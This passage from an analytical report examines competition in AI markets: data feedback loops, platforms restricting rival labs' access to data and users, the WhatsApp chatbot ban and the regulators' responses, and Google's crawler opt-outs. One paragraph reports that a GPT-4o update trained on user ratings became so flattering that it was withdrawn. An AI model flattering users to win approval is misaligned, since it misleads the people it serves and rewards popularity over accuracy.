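Data also goes out of date. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, include this in a model of AI developers. A firm's stock of useful data D changes at the rate

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

where Q is how much customers use its model, η is the share of that use it can turn into good training data, and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. If usage is steady, the stock settles at ηQ/μ. For example, when data loses half its value every year, a firm has the equivalent of about 1.4 years of logs however long it has been collecting them. An old archive then gives little protection against a newcomer that has attracted as many users.

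Zhang and Zhang call η/μ the flywheel intensity. They simulated four developers that were identical except that one began with 10% more data. At equal prices, a model that is 10% more capable attracts about 27% more customers. The four developers ended up with equal shares when the intensity was below about 1.5, but the one that started with more data took the whole market when it was higher.

That threshold shouldn't guide policy yet. Zhang and Zhang chose most of the model's settings to be roughly realistic and put their baseline at 1.2, just under the threshold, without measuring the intensity for any actual lab. The figure of 1.5 also doesn't match their formula for when equal shares become unstable, although they report that it closely does. With the stock of data at its steady level, η and μ cancel out of the formula. The model's settings then give a destabilizing force of 1.58 against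 a stabilizing force of 0.6, so equal shares would be unstable at any intensity. The ratio itself is the useful part of the model, because it treats how much a lab can learn from its users separately from how quickly those lessons expire.

### Web search

Search is the best-documented case of the loop. The evidence comes from the US government's antitrust suit against Google, in which a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. The judge's later decision on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), requires Google to share some of its data with rivals. According to that decision, people enter nine times more queries on Google than on all its competitors combined, and 19 times more on mobile devices. Google uses this data throughout the search process, from deciding which pages to crawl to ranking the results.

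An expert witness for the government compared a week of searches on Google and Bing. The court reported 3.7 million distinct phrases, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The correct total is probably 3.7 billion, since the plaintiffs' filing, reposted in part as *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, gives 3,708 million phrases and the same percentages. On phones, 98.4% of phrases appeared only on Google.

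These percentages depend more on the nine-to-one figure than they appear to. Each phrase counts once, however many people typed it, so rare phrases dominate the count. Google had about 90% of US queries in 2020 and Bing about 6%, so Google's share of the two engines' total was about 94%. If every phrase had occurred only once, 94% of them would have gone only to Google. The 93% therefore mostly reflects Google's advantage in volume. It also shows that even the largest search engine keeps receiving phrases that its main rival never receives, as one would expect if returns to data diminish slowly. Mehta found that Google's advantage was greatest for rare, local and very recent queries.

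Research is mixed on whether the extra data improves results. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite work by McAfee and colleagues, who found that a search engine with more users improves faster and that more data still helps "even at web scale". They also discuss Chiou and Tucker, who found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time. They argue that the change at Yahoo removed information about who had searched but left the total record of clicks intact. That may be right, but the result could also mean that old logs are worth little.

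Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and the data loop was only one of the causes. About half of all US queries came through browsers and phones where contracts made Google the default, and Google paid its distribution partners over $26 billion in 2021. More searches also brought in more advertising money, which helped pay for the next contracts. Mehta also attributed part of Google's success to its engineers and to Microsoft's slow start on mobile, and he declined to calculate how much of the data advantage came from the illegal contracts. The case shows that a data loop can reinforce a monopoly, but not that it can create one without defaults and money.

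### Chatbots and coding tools

An independent lab had the most chatbot users to learn from. According to Mehta, Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day. Meta AI received over 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. ChatGPT therefore had nearly nine times Gemini's traffic and more than twice the total of the other five.

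A chatbot as popular as ChatGPT is a data platform in its own right. If the entrenchment hypothesis is right about how strong the feedback loop is for chatbots, the loop could entrench OpenAI against Google, and separating labs from their parent companies' platforms would not prevent this. A platform-owned lab could still have better data for grounding, or a cheaper way to find users for its chatbot.

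*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, concluded that powerful data loops "seem to be largely absent" from generative AI. Its main evidence is how quickly rivals caught up with GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. It also argues that a conversation is harder to learn from automatically than a click on a search result. For example, someone who stops replying to a chatbot may be satisfied or may have given up.

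The speed of the catch-up is good evidence that early popularity didn't put OpenAI out of reach, but weaker evidence that user data adds nothing. Models learn most of what MMLU tests from pretraining text, whereas chat logs would be more likely to help with tone, vague requests and long tasks. Rivals' spending on computing power could also have outweighed a modest feedback loop. The paper's warning about model collapse isn't relevant here, since a user's correction is new human information. The paper also discloses that Farronato had joined an advisory council at Anthropic and that the other three authors had advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust.

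Asoni and colleagues write that loops could return if companies fine-tune models on proprietary data or build them into platforms that already collect a great deal of it. Google, Meta and SpaceX are all building models into such platforms. Radsch, by contrast, treats these loops as already a source of market power. Neither side has a measurement of how much better a model gets when it learns from ten times as many users.

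Coding tools offer the clearest public example of a gain from user data. In September 2025 Cursor, then still independent, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The system served over 400 million requests a day, and training made the model more likely to offer the kinds of suggestions that programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Each cycle of releasing a version and gathering reactions took up to two hours. Even if gathering reactions took the full two hours, a competitor with a tenth of the traffic could collect as many in about twenty hours, so having less traffic would slow it down but not shut it out.

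Agents that carry out longer programming tasks leave richer records that include the request, the files, the changes, the test results and the programmer's corrections. Much of the feedback comes from automatic tests, which are easier to trust than ratings. These records are valuable proprietary data for any lab with a popular coding tool. SpaceX gained a large source of them when it bought Cursor, while Anthropic and OpenAI have their own sources in Claude Code and Codex.

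Training on users' chat ratings can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that the ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. More data of that kind would have taught the model to flatter more reliably. A loop like this might still attract users, since people had rated the flattering answers highly. A product can therefore gain popularity from its data without becoming more capable.

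Labs can't train on everything they record. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Google had a similar setting for Gemini. Anthropic had mostly left consumer chats out of training until August 2025, when it asked people on its personal plans to choose whether to allow it, with training switched on by default. If they agreed, it would keep their new chats and coding sessions for up to five years instead of 30 days. All three labs excluded business customers' data by default. A lab that sells mainly to companies can therefore have a lot of usage but much less data to train on, which in Zhang and Zhang's terms means a high Q and a low η.

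## How platforms close their data and users to rival labs

A platform that owns a lab will refuse to license its data to a rival if the fee is smaller than the profit its own lab would lose. That loss depends on how many customers the data would keep from switching to the platform's product, so refusing is the more profitable choice when

C × d × m > F

C is the number of customers the rival loses without the data, after doing its best to replace it. d, which competition economists call the diversion ratio, is the share of those customers who move to the platform's own assistant, and m is the yearly profit on each one who moves. F is the yearly fee for the data minus the cost of supplying it.

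Suppose the rival would lose 4 million subscribers without the platform's data, 30% of them would switch to the platform's assistant, and each would bring in $100 a year in profit. Refusing to license it is worth $120 million a year to the platform's owner, so a fee of $60 million, the reported price of each of Reddit's two big licences, is too low. That fee could be enough if the rival has good substitutes for the data or its customers have many other assistants to choose from.

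| Situation | C | d | Gain from refusing | Choice at a fee of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 million | 30% | $120 million | Refuse |
| Licensed news replaces most of the posts | 1 million | 30% | $30 million | Sell |
| Customers have many other assistants | 4 million | 10% | $40 million | Sell |
| The platform owns no lab | 4 million | 0% | $0 | Sell |

A platform has reason to block scraping, the automated copying of web pages, whether it wants to withhold its data from rival labs or sell it to them. If a lab can scrape the data for free, refusing to license it won't keep the lab from getting it, and the lab won't pay for a licence. A ban on scraping is therefore poor evidence of foreclosure, the shutting out of rivals. Better evidence is whether a rival can buy the data at a price that leaves it able to compete.

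The inequality leaves out how much the rival would be willing to pay. If the rival also earns $100 per subscriber, losing 4 million of them costs it $400 million a year, so any fee between $120 million and $400 million would leave both companies better off than a refusal. Chicago school economists have used similar reasoning to argue that foreclosure is rarer than critics think. The reasoning works less well when a stronger rival would force both labs to cut prices, because their total profit then shrinks and there may be no fee that both would accept. Data is also hard to sell because the buyer learns its value only after training on it, and the seller can't take it back out of a model. A platform that expects its lead to compound will also count profits from later years when it decides whether to sell.

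Even when a platform has many rivals, it may do better by refusing to sell them its data. If it refuses one lab out of five, most of that lab's unhappy customers go to the other four. If it refuses all five, those customers have fewer good places to go, but the platform loses $300 million in fees instead of $60 million. Whether refusing all five is worth the lost fees depends on how many of the labs really need the data.

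### What two formal models add

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that rents out its AI model to other developers while competing with them. The input here is access to a finished model through an API, a connection for other companies' software, and not training data. The company never refuses outright. It can give its rivals slower or more limited service than its own application gets, and this pays when

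α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the profit from winning customers. α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the company's margin on its own application, s_U is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The right side is the access revenue the company loses when bad service drives rivals away. Rivals pay p for access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, and η measures how strongly that probability responds to q, the quality of service the rival gets.

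The trade-off is the same as in the simpler inequality, but the company has more ways to act on it. A regulator can easily see a refusal, but a slightly slower service is hard to tell from a busy server. In Besanson's two-period version, the company first treats everyone equally to attract developers. Once the developers have built their products around its model and would have to pay to switch, it worsens the service until they are barely willing to stay. Social networks and messaging apps can do the same with their APIs.

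Besanson writes that more rivals usually mean more discrimination, but this doesn't follow if all the companies have equal market shares. The expression in square brackets then equals 1, so the left side shrinks as more companies divide the market, and discrimination becomes less attractive unless the right side shrinks too.

The paper also estimates how much better four companies would treat their own applications than rivals', mostly on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates include 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The order is plausible, since Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and API customers and would lose the most by driving them away. But the numbers themselves are not usable, because with the paper's inputs for Google, its formula can't produce a value above about 0.12 at any market shares. An independent lab can have the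 same incentive as Google to favor its own applications. Besanson sees a risk that Anthropic will favor Claude Code over other coding tools that run on its models, though there was no public evidence of this in April 2026.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when integration helps. Its model has an established developer, a company that builds an application on the developer's AI model, and a newcomer with a competing model. The application company gets better at adapting the established model with use, but some of that experience is useless with any other model. If the developer and the application company merge, they stop charging each other a licence fee and invest more in the application, but the application is then tied to the in-house model.

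Suppose adapting the in-house model for the next version would cost 10 without experience, and adapting the newcomer's would cost 5. If experience saves 6, staying with the in-house model costs 4, so the merged company loses nothing by being tied to it. If experience saves 2, staying costs 8, and the company pays 3 more than it would for the newcomer's model, which counts against the benefits of merging. Xu and colleagues find that integration raises profits, consumer surplus and total welfare when this kind of learning is strong, and can lower all three when it is weak.

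Cursor fits the model well because it built its product on AI models from several developers before SpaceX bought it. Programmers may gain from the merger if Cursor's engineers learn a lot from working with Grok that they couldn't apply elsewhere, but may lose if the engineers would otherwise have kept switching to the best AI model. Any such loss depends on how far SpaceX ties the product to Grok. The model is less useful for exclusive posts or search logs, since nobody in it owns a stock of data that the newcomer needs.

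### X and Reddit

In December 2022, weeks after buying Twitter (now X), Elon Musk announced that he had paused OpenAI's access to its database. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year and that Musk thought this was too little. xAI did not exist yet, so the simplest explanation is a dispute over price, although Musk had also fallen out with OpenAI, which he had helped found.

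Prices then rose steeply. Twitter ended most free use of its API in 2023, and Wired reported in March of that year that the cheapest package for large companies cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. At that rate, the 350 million posts a day that SpaceX now counts would cost about $106 million a year, which is much more than Reddit's reported fee but which a frontier lab could afford.

X's terms that took effect on September 29, 2023 banned scraping and crawling for any purpose without written consent, and a new privacy policy of the same date allowed the company to train AI on public posts. From November 2024 the terms also set damages of $15,000 per million posts, about 18 times the 2023 API price, for anyone who viewed more than a million in a day. Musk had justified earlier limits on how many posts people could read by saying that AI companies were scraping so heavily that the site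 was getting worse for ordinary users.

On June 5, 2025, ten weeks after xAI bought X, the platform changed its developer agreement to prohibit using its API or content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Developers could no longer get training rights by paying the listed price, though X could still grant them under a separate contract. Server strain can't explain the new rule, because the rule applied even to customers who paid for every post they downloaded. This change fits the foreclosure inequality better than any other change at X.

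Grok kept its access to both archived and live posts, limited mainly by privacy law. In July 2024, users noticed that X had switched on a setting that let Grok train on their posts. The Irish data protection regulator took X to court, and the company agreed not to use posts that EU users published between May 7 and August 1 of that year.

Reddit also started by charging for access. In April 2023 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit didn't need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free, and from July the standard price was $0.24 per thousand API requests. But Reddit then sought buyers for its data, signing with Google in early 2024 and with OpenAI that May. In its IPO prospectus, it valued its data licences at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. This is what the inequality predicts for a company without a frontier lab, though the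 OpenAI deal had another possible motive, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of Reddit's largest shareholders.

A platform that sells its data can still leave some labs worse off. In mid-2024 Reddit blocked crawlers from companies that had not agreed to its conditions, and the news site 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine still showing new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that its deal with Google was the cause and said it couldn't get other companies to make promises about AI use. This affects independent labs less than X's approach does, because they can buy access to Reddit's data, as OpenAI did.

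Reddit also sued companies that didn't pay. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for breach of contract and unfair competition, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping businesses. It said they had collected Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that a test post visible only to Google's crawler had turned up in Perplexity's answers within hours. If Reddit is right, an owner can't easily sell its data to one company without some of it leaking to others.

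### YouTube, Meta and LinkedIn

YouTube's terms forbid automated access except by public search engines or with written permission, but OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4, according to an April 2024 New York Times investigation. The newspaper reported that some Google employees knew but did not act because Google had also transcribed videos for its own models. In July 2024, the investigative site Proof News found the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos in a dataset that Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce had used.

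Google trains its own models on YouTube videos while restricting rival labs' access to them. It confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it uses part of YouTube's library to train Gemini and its video generator, Veo. Google says it restricts other companies to give creators control over their work. Since December 2024, creators have been able to let outside companies train on their videos through a setting that is off by default. They have no equivalent setting to stop Google, which they would need to be protected from unwanted training. YouTube also still forbids unauthorized scraping, even by a lab that has a creator's permission to train.

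Meta forbids outsiders to collect data from Facebook and Instagram automatically without permission, citing privacy. It has heavily restricted its APIs since 2018, when it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and opened its replacement only to academic and non-profit researchers. Meta's own lab has trained on adults' public posts going back to 2007, a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024. The Irish regulator persuaded Meta to delay training on EU users' posts for about a year. That training started on May 27, 2025, four days after a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

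Privacy is a legitimate reason to keep outsiders away from private profiles, but a weaker one for denying rival labs the public posts that Meta's own lab can use. A user who dislikes AI training would have much the same complaint whether Meta or a rival used their posts. European users can object to Meta's training, which protects them from Meta but doesn't give rivals access to the data.

LinkedIn also bans scraping, citing its members' privacy, but it has trained AI on US members' profiles and posts since at least 2024 unless they opt out. It extended this to the EU and Canada in November 2025. The incentives of its owner, Microsoft, are harder to work out because Microsoft develops its own models, but its stake in OpenAI lets it recover part of what it loses when customers choose ChatGPT. Denying access to Anthropic or Google would therefore make more sense for Microsoft than denying it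 to OpenAI.

### How well the barriers hold

American courts have given platforms only limited help against the scraping of public pages. LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a start-up that analysed profiles to predict which employees might quit. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying pages anyone can view without logging in probably does not violate the main anti-hacking law. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

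Contract terms proved weaker against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Another judge in the same court dismissed X's case against Bright Data that May. The judge reasoned that X does not own its users' posts, and that letting it decide who may copy them would create a private copyright system in conflict with the federal one. X also hadn't shown that the scraping impaired its servers, so a better-documented claim of damage could succeed.

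Robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid, offers even less protection. In a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis, a federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that OpenAI had not circumvented an access control merely by ignoring the file, reasoning that it tells crawlers to stay out but does not block them. Publishers can still sue over the copying itself, but a platform that only hosts other people's posts usually holds no copyright in them.

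These rulings protect some kinds of data much better than others. Archives of public posts are the hardest to protect, because copies made before a ban still circulate and scrapers can spread their requests over many IP addresses. Live posts are easier to protect, because a lab that wants them for grounding has to get past the platform's defenses every day. Search logs, viewing times and private messages can't be scraped because they never appear on public pages. The barriers are therefore weakest around pretraining text, which independent labs can replace most easily, and strongest around interaction data. Google's position is different because many websites feel they can't refuse its crawler.

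### WhatsApp and access to customers

Platforms can also keep rivals away from users. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of the interface through which businesses connect their software to WhatsApp. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) reproduces the new terms, which prohibited AI providers from using the interface if AI was the main service on offer "rather than incidental or ancillary". Meta alone would decide whether AI was the main service. An airline could still answer customers with a chatbot, but ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia had to leave WhatsApp by January 15, 2026, while Meta AI stayed.

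WhatsApp's terms also limit what rival labs can do with its data. A business that hires an AI company to run its WhatsApp service may not let that company train general models on the messages, even in anonymous or aggregated form. The business may use them to fine-tune a model only for its own exclusive use.

Meta defended the ban mainly on grounds of cost. Gomes, who handled the company's appeal at Brazil's competition authority, summarizes the argument. WhatsApp charges businesses for marketing messages, for updates such as order reminders, and for login codes, but lets them reply to customers for free for 24 hours after each message a customer sends. A general chatbot replies only when someone writes to it, so all its messages were free. Meta said that this traffic strained its systems, that chatbot users kept asking Meta for support, and that it got nothing in return. It also said its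 rivals had their own apps and did not need WhatsApp.

The billing problem seems real, and even a messaging company with no assistant of its own would want to fix it. But such a company would probably charge chatbot makers a fee that covered its costs, since they would then be good customers. A total ban makes more sense for an owner that wants the chatbots' users for its own assistant. Meta AI also sends messages through WhatsApp's systems, although Meta pays for that traffic itself.

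The exclusion from WhatsApp was a much greater threat to small companies that build on other labs' models than to the frontier labs. OpenAI said in October 2025 that over 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users overall. Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, told the Brazilian authority that WhatsApp was the main way Brazilians reached them. The exclusion could still slow a frontier lab's growth in countries where people do almost everything on WhatsApp, and the lab would lose conversations it might have learned from.

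### The proceedings against Meta

Italy's competition authority acted first, opening an investigation in July 2025 because Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp and given it a more prominent place than competing services. In November, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened the case to include WhatsApp's new terms barring rival AI chatbots, and in December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025), but exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

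Brazil followed on January 12, 2026, after a complaint from Luzia and Zapia. Staff at its competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the ban or pay 250,000 reais a day. They noted that WhatsApp had over 150 million users in the country and considered a total ban disproportionate to the problems Meta described. A federal court suspended the order later that month, then reversed itself on March 3. The next day, CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order.

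Meta replaced the ban with a fee. From March 11 it would charge chatbot owners in Brazil $0.0625 for each ordinary reply, the same as for a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. A user who gets ten replies a day would cost the owner about $19 a month before computing costs, which a free assistant could hardly survive. Meta argued that the order prohibited only exclusion and that the fee was reasonable. In April CADE disagreed and kept the daily fine in force until Meta let the chatbots back in without extra charges. Gomes compared the fee to a constructive refusal to deal, which means refusing by offering terms that nobody can accept.

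The EU's case took a similar course. The European Commission opened its investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its first formal objections on February 9, 2026. On March 4, Meta said it would readmit rival assistants for a fee. This did not satisfy the Commission, which in April announced plans to restore the original conditions (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). In May, Meta offered one month of free access (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

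On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp within five working days on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access. If Meta disobeys, it can be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the market was moving so fast that it might otherwise have tipped before the investigation was over (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). She also said that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

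*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. The complaint has some merit, because even a neutral platform would want payment for heavy use, so the order gives rivals better terms than a competitive market probably would. But Meta had offered these terms itself for years, and the Commission would have needed much longer to work out a fair price.

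Italy closed its case on June 8 because the national authority had lost jurisdiction after the Commission extended the EU investigation to Italian territory in April, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Meta appealed the EU order at the EU's General Court in August.

*Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, predicts that the main investigation will depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company usually has to share its facilities only if a rival can't do business without them. Most AI assistants could not meet that test because they have their own apps. But in February 2025, in a dispute over Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed the test for platforms built for outside companies to use. The Commission seems to be relying on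 this exception, since it describes WhatsApp's interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties". The exception would be much harder to apply to search logs or private usage records, because their owners never opened them to anyone.

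## How a search engine collects training data that rivals are refused

Websites let Google copy their pages because they want to appear in its search results, which send them readers. They have no equally strong reason to let OpenAI or Anthropic copy them, so Google can collect text from publishers that refuse it to other AI labs. X and YouTube also give their owners an advantage, but it comes from what users post there.

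### From crawler to model

A crawler is a program that requests web pages and saves copies of them. Each crawler sends its name with its requests, and a site's robots.txt file lists which names may fetch which pages. OpenAI gathers training text with GPTBot, Anthropic uses ClaudeBot, and Google uses Googlebot to build its search index.

A publisher that blocks GPTBot loses nothing in Google Search and may later be able to sell OpenAI a licence. It can also stay in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI uses a different crawler for those. Blocking Googlebot, however, takes the site out of Google Search.

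Suppose a newspaper earns $10 million a year, 40% of it from readers who arrive through Google, and could license its articles to an AI lab for $200,000 a year. If it blocks OpenAI's crawler, it loses almost no revenue and keeps the chance of selling a license. Blocking Google's crawler would also preserve the chance of a sale, but would put $4 million a year at risk. The newspaper will therefore let Googlebot copy its articles even if it strongly objects to AI training, and Google doesn't have to pay for them.

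Google can then use that copy to list the page in search results, to ground a model's answer in an AI Overview (the generated summary that appears above the links), and to train models. In September 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, which lets publishers refuse some of these uses. Google's documentation describes it as a label that publishers put in robots.txt, while Google continues to fetch pages with its usual crawlers. The label only affects what Google does with the copy afterwards.

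Judge Amit Mehta described the label's limits in the full text of his remedies decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google-Extended keeps a site's content out of the training of Google's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind Gemini. It also stops Google from using the content to ground answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, its service for business customers. But Google can still fine-tune its search models on the same content and show it in AI Overviews. Until June 2026, publishers therefore had these choices:

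| Publisher's choice | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews and search models | Gemini training and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Included | Included | Included |
| Block Google-Extended | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Block Googlebot | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

A "nosnippet" tag kept a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removed the description under the page's ordinary search listing, which makes people less likely to click.

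### The Collins testimony and the 160 billion tokens

Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified on May 2, 2025, during the hearings on how to remedy Google's search monopoly. According to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a Justice Department lawyer asked him whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train on data that publishers had opted out of. Collins replied, "Correct — for use in search."

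The lawyer then produced an internal Google document from August 26, 2024. It recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. Collins confirmed to Mehta that this was half. The document also listed YouTube videos and records of search sessions as data that could improve Google's models.

*Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing, 2026) treats the 160 billion tokens as Google's training corpus and concludes that honoring the opt-outs everywhere would have removed roughly half of it. That is almost certainly wrong, because frontier training sets run to trillions of tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion in 2024, and Google's own Gemma 2, a much smaller model than Gemini, was trained on up to 13 trillion the same year. The 160 billion tokens would be only about 1% of either. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train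 AI despite opt-outs*, which Jing links to, describes them as text intended for AI training, not as the whole corpus.

Google removed half the text because of opt-outs, which also suggests that the document describes a subset. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from C4's most important sources. A random sample of the web would not have lost half its text to opt-outs. The document probably describes a selection rich in news and other professional writing, whose publishers opt out most often.

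Eighty billion tokens is enough for about 75 million articles of 800 words. Adding them to a training set of 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss predicted by the published scaling law by only about 0.0001, though that average understates the value of accurate reporting on obscure subjects. These publishers matter more to a lab that wants good answers about current events than to one that wants a large corpus.

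Collins's testimony shows that the search division was free to train on the removed text, but not that it did so. It also indicates that Google's frontier lab gave the text up, much as OpenAI does when it complies with a site's block on GPTBot. The advantage therefore went to Google's search products more than to Gemini. This distinction has become less reassuring for rivals because one of those products, AI Mode, is a conversational form of search that does much the same job as ChatGPT. In May 2026, Google announced that it would combine AI Mode and AI Overviews into a single AI search.

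### How many publishers block each crawler

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, while 24% blocked Google-Extended. Almost every site that blocked Google-Extended also blocked OpenAI. Among the American sites, 79% blocked OpenAI. Jing cites the survey as evidence that a large majority of major news publishers block OpenAI, which was true of the American sites but not of the whole sample.

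BuzzStream, a marketing software company, later checked 100 leading American and British news sites and found that 69% blocked ClaudeBot, 62% blocked GPTBot and 46% blocked Google-Extended. Google therefore still had permission to train Gemini on more of these sites than OpenAI or Anthropic had for their own models.

Fear of losing search traffic can't fully explain that difference. Blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from Google's results, and according to Google's documentation, as reported by Search Engine Journal, it doesn't affect ranking either. Some publishers may not believe this. Others may see little point in blocking Gemini while AI Overviews can still use their articles. The surveys support the claim that publishers treat Google more leniently, but they don't measure how much power Google has over them. Measuring that would require knowing how many publishers would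 block Googlebot if they could keep their search traffic.

Blocking rates also overstate how much data rivals lack, since a lab can ignore robots.txt, train on older copies of the pages or buy a licence. Google's advantage is fresh, permitted access to sites whose owners would rather charge for it.

### The argument that Google ties search to AI

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also accept a second. Jing argues that Google does this by giving publishers a place in its search results only if they also let it use their content for AI. Google can impose these terms because it is close to being a monopsonist, a buyer that sellers can't avoid. Jing adds that Google considered and rejected more genuine choices, such as letting publishers allow training but not grounding.

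Most versions of this argument are about harm to publishers, who lose readers and licence fees. Jing extends it to rival labs and urges them to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic have to negotiate for text, risk a lawsuit or go without, while Google gets the same text free through its power in search. Antitrust lawyers call this leveraging, the use of a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another.

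One of Jing's supporting claims, that Google never made it explicit to publishers that AI Overviews fell outside Google-Extended, is too strong. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* reported that when Google introduced Google-Extended, a spokesperson told site owners to keep using the Googlebot controls for search, including the experiment that became AI Overviews. But that advice was about how content appears in results, so a publisher could have read it without realizing that the search division might also train on the content.

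Google's main reply is that AI answers are part of one integrated search product, which would mean there is no second product to tie. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), summarizes the case Google made to the regulator. Google warned that keeping a publisher's text out of fine-tuning could make its systems worse at judging how relevant that publisher's pages are. The warning is reasonable for models that also rank results. But Google later confirmed that it could keep withheld text out of the fine-tuning of models used only to write AI answers, so using text for ranking and using it for AI answers are easier to separate than Google's argument suggests.

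Google also told the CMA that separate controls for training and grounding outside search would let publishers free-ride by allowing grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the product possible. This would be a good objection if visits adequately compensated publishers for both uses, but publishers dispute that visits are enough even for one.

The traffic figures mostly support the publishers' case. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that people click on a link inside an AI summary about 1% of the time. It also cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the share of Google news searches ending without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. If so, the share with at least one click fell from 44% to about 31%, and news searches would have had to grow by about 40% to produce as many searches with a click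 as before. Mehta found that Google searches in the United States had risen by only 1.5 to 2% since AI Overviews were introduced. His figure covers all searches while Similarweb's covers only news, and AI Overviews may not be the only cause of either change, but the gap between the growth needed and the growth he found is very large.

Falling traffic also weakens Google's position. If the newspaper in the earlier example earned only $100,000 a year from Google's visitors, it would do better to block Googlebot and look for a buyer for its text. Google can get the text for free only while it sends publishers enough readers to make blocking it too expensive.

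### What American courts have decided

In the search case, the Justice Department asked Mehta to order Google to let publishers opt out of each of its products separately. Mehta refused because Google had broken the law through its contracts with phone makers, carriers and browser companies, and its treatment of websites was unrelated to those contracts. He accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but the court had not heard from any of them. His refusal left open whether a publisher with better evidence could win its own case.

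He also declined to ban exclusive content deals between Google and publishers, because the government had not shown that any existed. Google's expert testified that publishers commonly sell to several AI companies, which is evidence against the idea that rivals are shut out, although it applies mainly to publishers large enough to get a deal.

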